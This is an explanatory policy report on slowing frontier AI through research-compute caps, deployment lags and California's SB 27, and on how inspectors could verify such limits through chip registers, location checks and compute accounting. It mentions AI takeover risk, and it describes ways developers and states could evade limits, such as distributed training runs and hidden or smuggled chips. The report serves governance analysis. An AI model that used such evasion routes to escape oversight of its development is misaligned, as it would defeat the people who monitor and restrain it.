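A percentage cap and a fixed cap would affect competition differently. If every company could use 20% of its chips for research, a company with a million chips could use 200,000, while one with 100,000 could use only 20,000. The larger company would keep its tenfold advantage. A fixed cap of 20,000 research chips per company would remove that advantage, so the smaller company would welcome it and the larger one would fight it.

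A regulator could also choose something between the two. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests caps that rise over time at an adjustable rate. If the fixed cap in the table rose by 50% a year, it would allow about 68 units after three years. The essay also suggests taxing research compute below the cap at progressively higher rates, and limiting single training runs as further protection against evasion.

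AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, sets minimum shares for other uses instead. A developer might have to use at least 70% of its compute for serving customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. By the formula above, going from 60% to 5% would set research compute back by about two years and three months.

AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from research done with the compute set aside for safety, so that auditors would not have to separate safety research from capabilities research. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay for work that its competitors could also use. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of any experiment they had to publish, which would make the safety research less useful. The group would start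 with a minimum share of perhaps 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

### A waiting period for new models

A deployment lag is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to speed up its own AI research. It does not limit the amount of compute. AI Futures Project suggests a lag of about nine months. A model that finished training in January could go on sale at once, but the developer's own researchers would have to use older models until October. The public would get to know each model before the developer used it to build the next one.

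The lag has more effect when AI is improving quickly. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every year, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about 60% as long as a new model can. If the length doubles every three months, the old model can handle tasks only an eighth as long. AI Futures Project therefore hopes that people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid might accept a lag, since they would expect it to make little difference.

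elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider research-compute caps about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag does more later on. They also describe a freeze, under which developers could never use models above a chosen level of capability for AI research. Even a lag requires some account of compute, as Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), because a developer could break the rule on chips that nobody was monitoring.

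### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines a cap on research compute with a deployment lag. The bill would also require frontier developers to publish monthly reports on their models and compute use, as White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (2026). Becker said it would apply to the five companies moving fastest but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

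The cap and the lag would apply from 1 April 2027 to a developer that had spent more than $1 billion, including staff pay, on frontier AI research in the previous 12 months, and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the details in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

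During the waiting period, a developer could train and test the new model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve its training methods. The period would run from the last change to the model's parameters, so each update would restart it. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the lag every quarter. From July 2027, the office could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety.

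The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the lag, so its strictness is almost entirely undecided. At the illustrative growth rate used above, a company that now uses 60% of its compute for research would lose about two months of growth in research compute under a 50% cap, and about twenty months under a 10% cap.

The maximum fine is also incomplete. It would be the greater of $1 million per violation per day and a percentage of worldwide revenue, but the percentage is blank. At $1 million a day, one violation lasting a year would cost $365 million, which a company with a multibillion-dollar research budget might be willing to pay.

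Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but writes that a year earlier he would have been too worried about how officials might use it to do so. He reports that one OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, supports some of its provisions but doubts that a cap on the share of compute is the right measure. Other California lawmakers wanted to go further and on the same day proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

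An April start would be very fast, because California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, and an earlier date requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress could also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal act that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. Lifland and colleagues worry that even April may be too late, because they expect AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027.

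They also see several ways around the rules. Each developer could choose how to count its operations, so one with many kinds of chips could pick the method that made its research share look smallest. The rules would not require independent checks of the reports until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap began. A start-up could use a developer's newest model for AI research without any waiting period, and the results might then reach the developer.

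Lifland and colleagues worry most that the cap and the lag cover only models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer could do its research with smaller models. They think methods are probably improving fast enough for a new model just below that threshold to beat any larger model old enough to satisfy a lag of several months.

For a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP to match a nine-month-old model trained with 10²⁶, methods would have to improve more than twentyfold a year, much faster than the draft treaty's estimate of past progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year, the new model would match a nine-month-old model trained with only about 2.3 × 10²⁵. But AI may already be speeding up the search for better methods, and a small model can learn from the output of a large one. Lifland and colleagues therefore want legislators to remove or rewrite the exemption.

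## Would a limit on compute slow AI down?

How long a compute cap would slow AI depends on how much compute developers need to improve their methods. If they can find better methods with small experiments, the cap delays progress for a while and then stops working. If better methods take a great deal of compute to discover or use, the cap also slows improvements in methods.

### How fast methods improve

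*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how fast methods improve. They collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and calculated how much compute a developer needed to reach a given score. The amount halved about every eight months, though the halving time could have been anywhere from 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means that methods improved by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which people usually round to three. Growth in compute contributed more to progress than better methods did.

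*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the estimate with two later figures that seem to support it, Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and a threefold rate from *The Price of Progress* (2025). But the threefold rate measures the falling price of running models, and the effect of a cap on training depends on how quickly models become cheaper to train.

Other estimates vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the rate at about 1.6 times a year for a model of fixed size and a fixed amount of data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest training run that has reached each level of capability, and its estimate of 60 times a year depends on subjective weights for those levels. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and learn from the leaders' models, so they should improve faster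 than the leaders. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has a related limitation, because it treats cheaper versions of existing capabilities and entirely new capabilities as the same kind of progress.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes most algorithmic gains to better data. Part of its evidence is that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, were each earning around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI developers. A compute cap would not stop a developer from buying better data.

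### Whether better methods need large experiments

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, removed one algorithmic improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and they saved about the same share in larger models as in smaller ones.

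The transformer, by contrast, saved more compute in larger runs. In the team's tests, an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the notable training runs of 2023, the team estimated that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between model size and data also helped more in large runs. Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of data, and fixing this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

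The gains that the team counted from 2012 to 2023 multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the better balance of model size and data account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. All the other improvements together came to a factor of only 2.6.

Compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year over the same period. Some of the progress that looks like steady invention may therefore have come from using the same methods in larger runs, and a fixed cap would stop that part. A cap could also cause researchers to miss good ideas, because a method that works well only at large scale may look useless in a small test.

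The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which design is used as the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, needs about half the compute of an ordinary transformer at any size. If developers build larger models of this type each year, the models' algorithmic efficiency doesn't improve relative to ordinary transformers, but it improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, an older design. A historical rate measured against an old design is therefore a poor guide to future gains.

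The main weakness is the extrapolation from small models. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 has about 14,000 times as many. Developers have put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than transformers, so the gap between them may also be smaller than it looks. The study ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

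In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), however, Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, found evidence that researchers could still make many algorithmic advances under a limit on compute. He listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. A quarter needed hardly any, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. A researcher limited to eight H100 chips, or to the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019, could still have developed about half of the 36.

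Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including all the test models in the original paper. A run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would use 25,000 times as much compute. Both findings can therefore be true, because an idea can take little compute to discover and still bring most of its benefit in large training runs.

Barnett counted only published successes, which leaves out failed experiments and the later work of checking that an idea still helps at full size. Both would make a cap more effective than it appears from his numbers. Researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, though, which would make a cap less effective. The compute used to develop a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation would take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and a limit that would once have stopped almost no innovations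 would stop more of them.

### How a fixed cap erodes

If efficiency triples every year, a training run that uses 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now will match one that uses 3³ × 10²⁴ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | What 10²⁴ FLOP would match after three years | Years until it matches 10²⁶ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
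| Gundlach, fixed size and data | 1.6 times | 4 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| MIRI, catching up | 60 times | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 |

Even within the range Ho's team considered plausible, the answer after three years could be anywhere from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁶. The 2 × 10²⁹ figure is far beyond any training run so far, so it shows only that anyone catching up at that rate for three years would overtake the leaders.

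A cap might lose its effect more slowly than the middle rows imply. In training runs as small as those of Gundlach's team, all known improvements together raised efficiency less than a hundredfold over eleven years, or about 1.5 times a year. But a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is well below the compute used to train existing models. A developer working under it would at first be catching up with capabilities that others had already achieved, which is the easiest kind of progress.

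*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that methods for the main stage of training improve several-fold each year. If methods improve quickly enough, the review explains, then soon after the leading models can help a novice make a biological weapon, novices will be able to afford to train such a model themselves.

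### Other ways around a training cap

A developer can also use more compute when a model runs. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this helps as much as training with ten times the compute. A cap on training compute would not prevent this. But it is expensive, because the developer pays for the extra steps every time someone uses the model. Doing enough of it to be dangerous may also take so many chips that inspectors would already be watching them.

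Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a small training run benefit from a large one done by somebody else. A compute cap that prevented anyone from training stronger models would eventually leave less to copy, but the outputs of existing models would still be available.

Developers could also spread a run over many sites. Each site would train its own copy of the model and periodically exchange updates with the others, so the sites wouldn't need the very fast connections used inside a data centre. At the speed assumed earlier, a hundred sites with 16 H100s each would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days if splitting the run caused no loss of efficiency. Governments could respond by limiting memory at unregistered sites or looking for unusual internet traffic. They could also lower the 16-chip limit, but that would require more intrusive searches.

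### Thresholds as a filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models were overtaking much larger ones from a year or two before, and better data, distillation and extra compute during use all improved models without being reflected in their total training compute. She expected fixed thresholds to miss dangerous models, and recommended updating thresholds as the field changed and combining them with other measures of risk.

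Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year, but only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine which precautions each one needs. A regulator can calculate training compute before a model exists, the number is hard to dispute, and a threshold spares small developers.

This defence does not apply to caps. If a filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some extra testing and paperwork, whereas a cap would forbid anyone to build it. A regulator using a filter can also examine a small model that it missed but that looks dangerous, while a cap does not restrict models below it.

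Reasoning models arrived within months of this exchange and strengthened Hooker's argument, but lawmakers have mostly kept compute thresholds and added other tests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that American bills often combine a high compute threshold with a minimum cost or revenue, and the EU can add smaller models case by case. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, who supported a ban, had already conceded in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), their plan for a single world laboratory, that a compute threshold might become unworkable as advanced models got smaller and cheaper.

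### Whether automated researchers would still need compute

AI systems can now do part of AI research, so a developer could put far more effort into finding better methods without hiring anyone. Whether this would make a cap on compute ineffective depends on how much progress clever researchers can make without experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics. Research effort F depends on research compute K and labour L, human or artificial:

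F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose that γ is ½, that compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, and that AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold and can keep rising as labour grows. If σ is ½, it rises to 1.98 and can never pass 2, however many AI researchers are added. In the second case, a limit on research compute would still limit research effort even if research were fully automated.

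Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. That gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute can easily replace each other. But experiments have to grow with the largest models to be informative, and the cost of a nearly full-size experiment rose faster than wages. When the calculation uses nearly full-size experiments instead of raw compute, σ is about zero, which means more labour adds almost nothing without more experiments.

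The answer depends on which model is right, and the data can't show which one is. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. In the model with near-full-size experiments, this assumption effectively fixes the number of experiments in advance.

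Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates compute into what is used for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training. It shows how a shortage of any of these, or of human labour, could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu's concern about experiments but leaves it out of its model.

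The effect of a compute cap depends on what it covers. A cap on research compute limits both experiments and AI systems that do research, since both run on chips. A cap on the size of each training run limits neither. It could even make research easier if Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, because the largest permitted model would stay the same size while companies bought more chips. If a company's compute tripled every year, it could run 27 times as many full-size experiments after three years.

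### How much delay a limit would buy

Dean and Larsen of AI Futures Project expect a 15% research-compute cap to gain a year, which they think would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to negotiate something more durable. Their colleagues' analysis of SB 27 gives a similar estimate for the bill's cap and lag together: "quite optimistically, a year or so".

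A lag on its own may gain less time. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research, and committed Anthropic to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated this proposal with AI Futures Project's model. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than the wait because slower early progress also delays later progress. It is still short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, but 126 days is only about a third of a year.

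All these figures come from versions of one group's model, so their agreement is weak evidence. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) takes a model based on that group's and changes only how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a promising test result will be useful in practice. In that model, AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything by June 2027 if this judgment improves quickly, and in February 2029 if it improves more slowly. This 20-month difference is larger than the delay anyone expects from these caps and lags.

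*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is at the other extreme and assumes that compute is the only limit on finding better methods. OpenAI's spending plans implied slower growth in compute from about 2028. On that path, AI would complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. If this model is right, a cap on compute would slow AI a great deal. To test their model, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared AI models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They found that the length of tasks the AI models could complete rose with training compute roughly as they had predicted.

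More recent data count against the model. It is based on a period when the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, nearly the same rate as compute. In November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Something other than compute now seems to be speeding up progress, so a limit on compute might not slow it.

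The timing of the delay matters as well as its length. AI Futures Project objects that a cap on the share of research compute causes most of its delay while AI is still fairly weak, when extra time is less useful to safety researchers. It would prefer the delay later, when the risks are greater and AI could help with the safety work. It also thinks that slowing down in one country can gain at most a year or so before a rival catches up.

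### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

In 2023 Nora Belrose, an AI researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued that a pause would probably backfire. Companies would keep buying chips and improving their methods during it. When it ended, they could use all of these at once, and AI would improve suddenly rather than in steps that safety researchers could study. Leicht, who takes pacing seriously, also calls it a "blunder" to stop and then resume in a worse position.

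The size of the jump depends on what the policy stops. Suppose that chips and methods each improve threefold a year and the policy lasts three years:

- After a complete halt to training, the next model could use 27 times the chips and methods 27 times as good, for a combined jump of 729.
- Under a fixed cap on each run, companies would use the better methods as they found them, so only the factor of 27 from the chips would be waiting.
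- If companies had to cut their research share from 60% to 20% of compute, lifting the rule would triple their research compute overnight.

Belrose's objection is therefore strongest against a complete halt with a fixed end date and much weaker against pacing. A government could also raise a cap gradually instead of removing it, or limit chip production in the meantime, as the draft treaty would allow. Methods would probably also improve more slowly during a halt, because researchers could not test them at full size. But if some ideas work only at large scale, companies would have a store of untested ones when the halt ended, and nobody could predict which would produce a leap.

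The risk is greater if a limit collapses than if it ends on schedule. AI Futures Project, which supports an international slowdown, calls the idle or diverted chips "dry tinder" that could allow very rapid progress if the agreement broke down. It proposes a scheme called mutually assured compute destruction to keep either side from exploiting those chips. This scheme would be hard to negotiate. A government that could not arrange a gradual exit might be better off with a mild limit than a strict one.

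### Losing the ability to restrain AI

A government that waits to limit compute may lose the option. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) assumes the limit would resemble the draft treaty and looks for events that would make it unworkable, such as chips spreading undetected or companies becoming too influential to restrain.

He thinks some of these are reversible. Voters can turn against the companies, and a government that refuses inspections can change its mind. But chips that have spread to thousands of small owners would be hard to collect again, and better methods are almost impossible to take back once they have been published.

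A dangerous model, once trained, would be just as hard to undo. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even if a company deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to a rival country that no copy remained. If the model could do AI research by itself, monitoring human researchers would no longer be enough to stop better methods from being developed. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent dangerous models from being trained at all, and thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research.

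He recommends measures that would not slow anyone down yet. Governments would find out where the AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, encourage small users to rent computing time instead of buying chips, and keep chipmaking equipment in only a few countries. They would also require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and start exchanging information with rival governments.

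Barnett advises acting early because nobody can say in advance when it will be too late. This argument would have justified acting in any previous year and will justify it in any future one, so it needs some care. It is more convincing for his less burdensome measures, such as a register of large chip clusters, than for measures that reduce people's access to computers. A register would also be useful to someone who doubts that a cap will ever be necessary, since it would show how much compute a cap would have to cover.

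## Could inspectors tell whether a limit is being kept?

A government could register every large cluster of AI chips it knew about and still not know how many it had missed. Verification means checking that another party is keeping to a limit. In 2025, Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford University's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative noted that countries' willingness to sign an AI agreement can depend on whether they could verify compliance.

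Inspectors would need to find out where the chips are, what those chips are doing and whether anyone is carrying out banned research. These are the main methods:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How intrusive it is | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Chips that nobody can account for | Secret resale | Mildly | Sales records exist, but a central register does not |
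| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres | Small sites, and what any site is used for | Hardly at all | In use |
| Visits and cameras | Chips missing from declared sites | Undeclared sites | Very | Possible now |
| Location checks | Chips in the wrong country | Who is using them | Mildly | In early use |
| Checks on computing records | Large training runs | Small experiments | Very, without special equipment | Needs development |
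| Security processors attached to chips | Unapproved uses | Uses that a skilled state disguises | Mildly, if the design works | Needs development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Projects with few or loyal staff | Very, for researchers | Possible now |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, but that most of the methods it examines need years of development. Until those methods are ready, inspectors would need much more physical access to make up for the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart wrote the study for MIRI, which wants an international halt and so has a reason to hope that one is enforceable. But they assume that the cheaters are well-funded governments, which makes verification harder.

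### Finding the chips

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves, and its owner would then declare where it went. At the declared sites, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart trust this more than searching for secret data centres, because a developer can spread a training run over many small sites.

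The count would have to be very accurate. If factories had made ten million chips and owners could account for 99% of them, the missing 1% would be 100,000 chips, enough for a frontier data centre. Some of those would be broken chips that somebody threw away without reporting it.

Satellite images and electricity records offer a partial check on the register. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 need about 140 megawatts. A site of that size has large substations and cooling plants that are visible from space, and Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to follow the construction of the largest American data centres. A site with a thousand H100s is harder to spot because it needs only 1.4 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory. Satellite images also cannot show whether a data centre is training an AI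 model or storing photographs.

### How well governments track chips now

American export controls are the best available test of chip tracking, and so far the results are poor. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that AI chips are reaching China and other unauthorised countries, though nobody knows how many. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

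The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls on chips. It has no reliable way of knowing where a chip ends up after its first export, according to a researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* BIS is also badly short of resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some suspicious shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can expose a smuggling route, but they are not a practical way to track millions of chips.

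In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men with sending restricted servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. No court has yet tested these allegations at trial. If the servers sent to China cost as much per chip as H100s did, they held about 16,000 chips, which could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days.

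The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, two people used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and move them onto the dummies. An inspector who only counted servers and read labels could miss this, but switching on a random sample would reveal the dummies.

The case has since grown to include Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that on 8 December prosecutors charged a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, with financing servers for Megaspeed and helping to ship them to China. Prosecutors describe Shao as a fugitive. According to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026), one defendant allegedly told a broker to buy more than 1,000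 servers through a Japanese front company and send them to Megaspeed. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and federal agents visited the company. The first criminal charge connected with Megaspeed came about eighteen months after that visit. A developer could complete several training runs in that time, so a process this slow might lead to punishment for a violation but could not interrupt it.

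Smuggling cases are an imperfect guide to how well inspectors could verify a treaty. China has not agreed to American export controls and has no duty to let American inspectors look for smuggled chips, whereas a treaty could give them access to Chinese data centres. But a government that broke a treaty could hide chips much more effectively than a few smugglers can.

### Chips that report their location

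Timing a chip's replies to signals sent over the internet could help inspectors verify where it is. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds. Timing replies to several servers in different places can narrow down a chip's position.

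A smuggler can delay a chip's answer to a server but can't make it arrive sooner, so the chip can seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. This makes the method harder to fool than GPS, though it is less precise, as *Location Verification for AI Chips* by the think tank IAPS explains. IAPS expects developers could add it to chips fairly cheaply with software alone. But each chip has to sign its answers with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another computer could answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart want better protection against tampering.

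Nvidia has already built such a system, called Fleet Intelligence. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, and uses signal delays and data from the servers. In late November 2026 Nvidia announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to install it, but gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, but not whether it is in Singapore or a Malaysian data centre just across the water.

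Congress may soon make location checks on chips compulsory. The Chip Security Act would allow locations to be checked through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, recalls that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet them, though they put nothing in writing (*Newsroom America's Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). By 9 December the bill was part of the House's final version of the annual defence act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

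CSET recommends that an independent, government-certified organisation run signal checks combined with inspections. It expects this system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention. A chip that stops responding may be in China, or it may just be broken or unplugged.

Location also does not show who is using a chip. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or helping a firm with ties to China train a model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. The Commerce Department tried to deal with this in November 2026 by requiring a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the seller knows that the centre will rent "significant" computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote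 Access*, 2026).

The rule treats anything above a total processing performance of 12 million as significant. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks. The threshold is low enough for a rule designed to slow a rival's industry, but too high for a treaty that bans runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

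### What are the known chips doing?

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can calculate the most computation it could have done. They then have to confirm that the site spent enough of its time on permitted work to rule out a banned run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 of them. To rule out such a run within the month, inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the site's chip-hours. Even if only 5% went unexplained each month, that would be enough for a banned run in about two months. Inspection would be far easier under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, because the whole site would need almost ten months to reach it.

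A company could keep a record of its computing, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts to see whether they got the same results. If a fraction f of the record is false and they check n parts, the chance of finding at least one false part is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of the record is false, 30 checks would expose the fraud 96% of the time. That falls to 26% if only 1% is false, and inspectors would then need about 300 checks to reach 95%. Inspectors would also need a computer that both countries trusted not to leak the company's code, and no such computer exists yet.

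Inspectors could try to tell training from answering questions by measuring electricity use from outside, since the two draw power in different patterns. This would reveal fewer secrets, but a government that wanted to cheat could disguise the pattern. Scher and Thiergart doubt the method would work without at least temporary access to the code.

They are more hopeful about restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and a very slow link to the outside. Answers to users are text and take up little space, but chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous updates. One full update to a model the size of Llama 3.1 is about 810 gigabytes, which would take more than nine days to send over a link that carried one megabyte a second. The same link could carry hundreds of thousands of words of text every second.

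This would require only small changes to existing technology, plus inspectors to check that nobody had added a faster cable. But a group of 128 H100s could still train a model on its own, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months at the speed assumed earlier. Better methods of training over slow connections would also weaken the restriction.

A more ambitious design attaches a security processor to each AI chip. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. A sealed case would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Nvidia's tracking software is much simpler, so its use on 100,000 chips is little evidence that these processors would withstand an attack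 by a government.

Inspectors who used several methods would depend less on any one of them. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND proposed six largely independent layers of verification, some based on hardware and some on people. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the six together would catch 98% of violations. The figure would be lower if one trick, such as moving the work to an undeclared site, could defeat several layers at once.

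### Is anyone doing banned research?

Research is harder to monitor than training because it needs so little equipment. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, his paper, therefore deals mainly with people and organisations. It lists 28 possible measures, a few of which would prevent violations rather than detect them.

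An agreement could require companies with the skills to break it, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to declare themselves to inspectors. The companies would have to register their research plans and have an AI system check their code for forbidden methods. Several employees from different departments might also sign regular statements that no banned research was under way. Testing a company's models could reveal a sudden improvement that its declared work did not explain. These checks would catch a company that was careless or had dishonest managers, but would not find an undeclared laboratory.

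Finding a secret laboratory would depend mostly on spies, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher suggests large rewards, like those the US securities regulator offers for reporting fraud, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also search buildings at short notice, with permission from an international judge. He also suggests lie detectors. The evidence that they work is weak, but he argues that even an unreliable signal can prompt further investigation.

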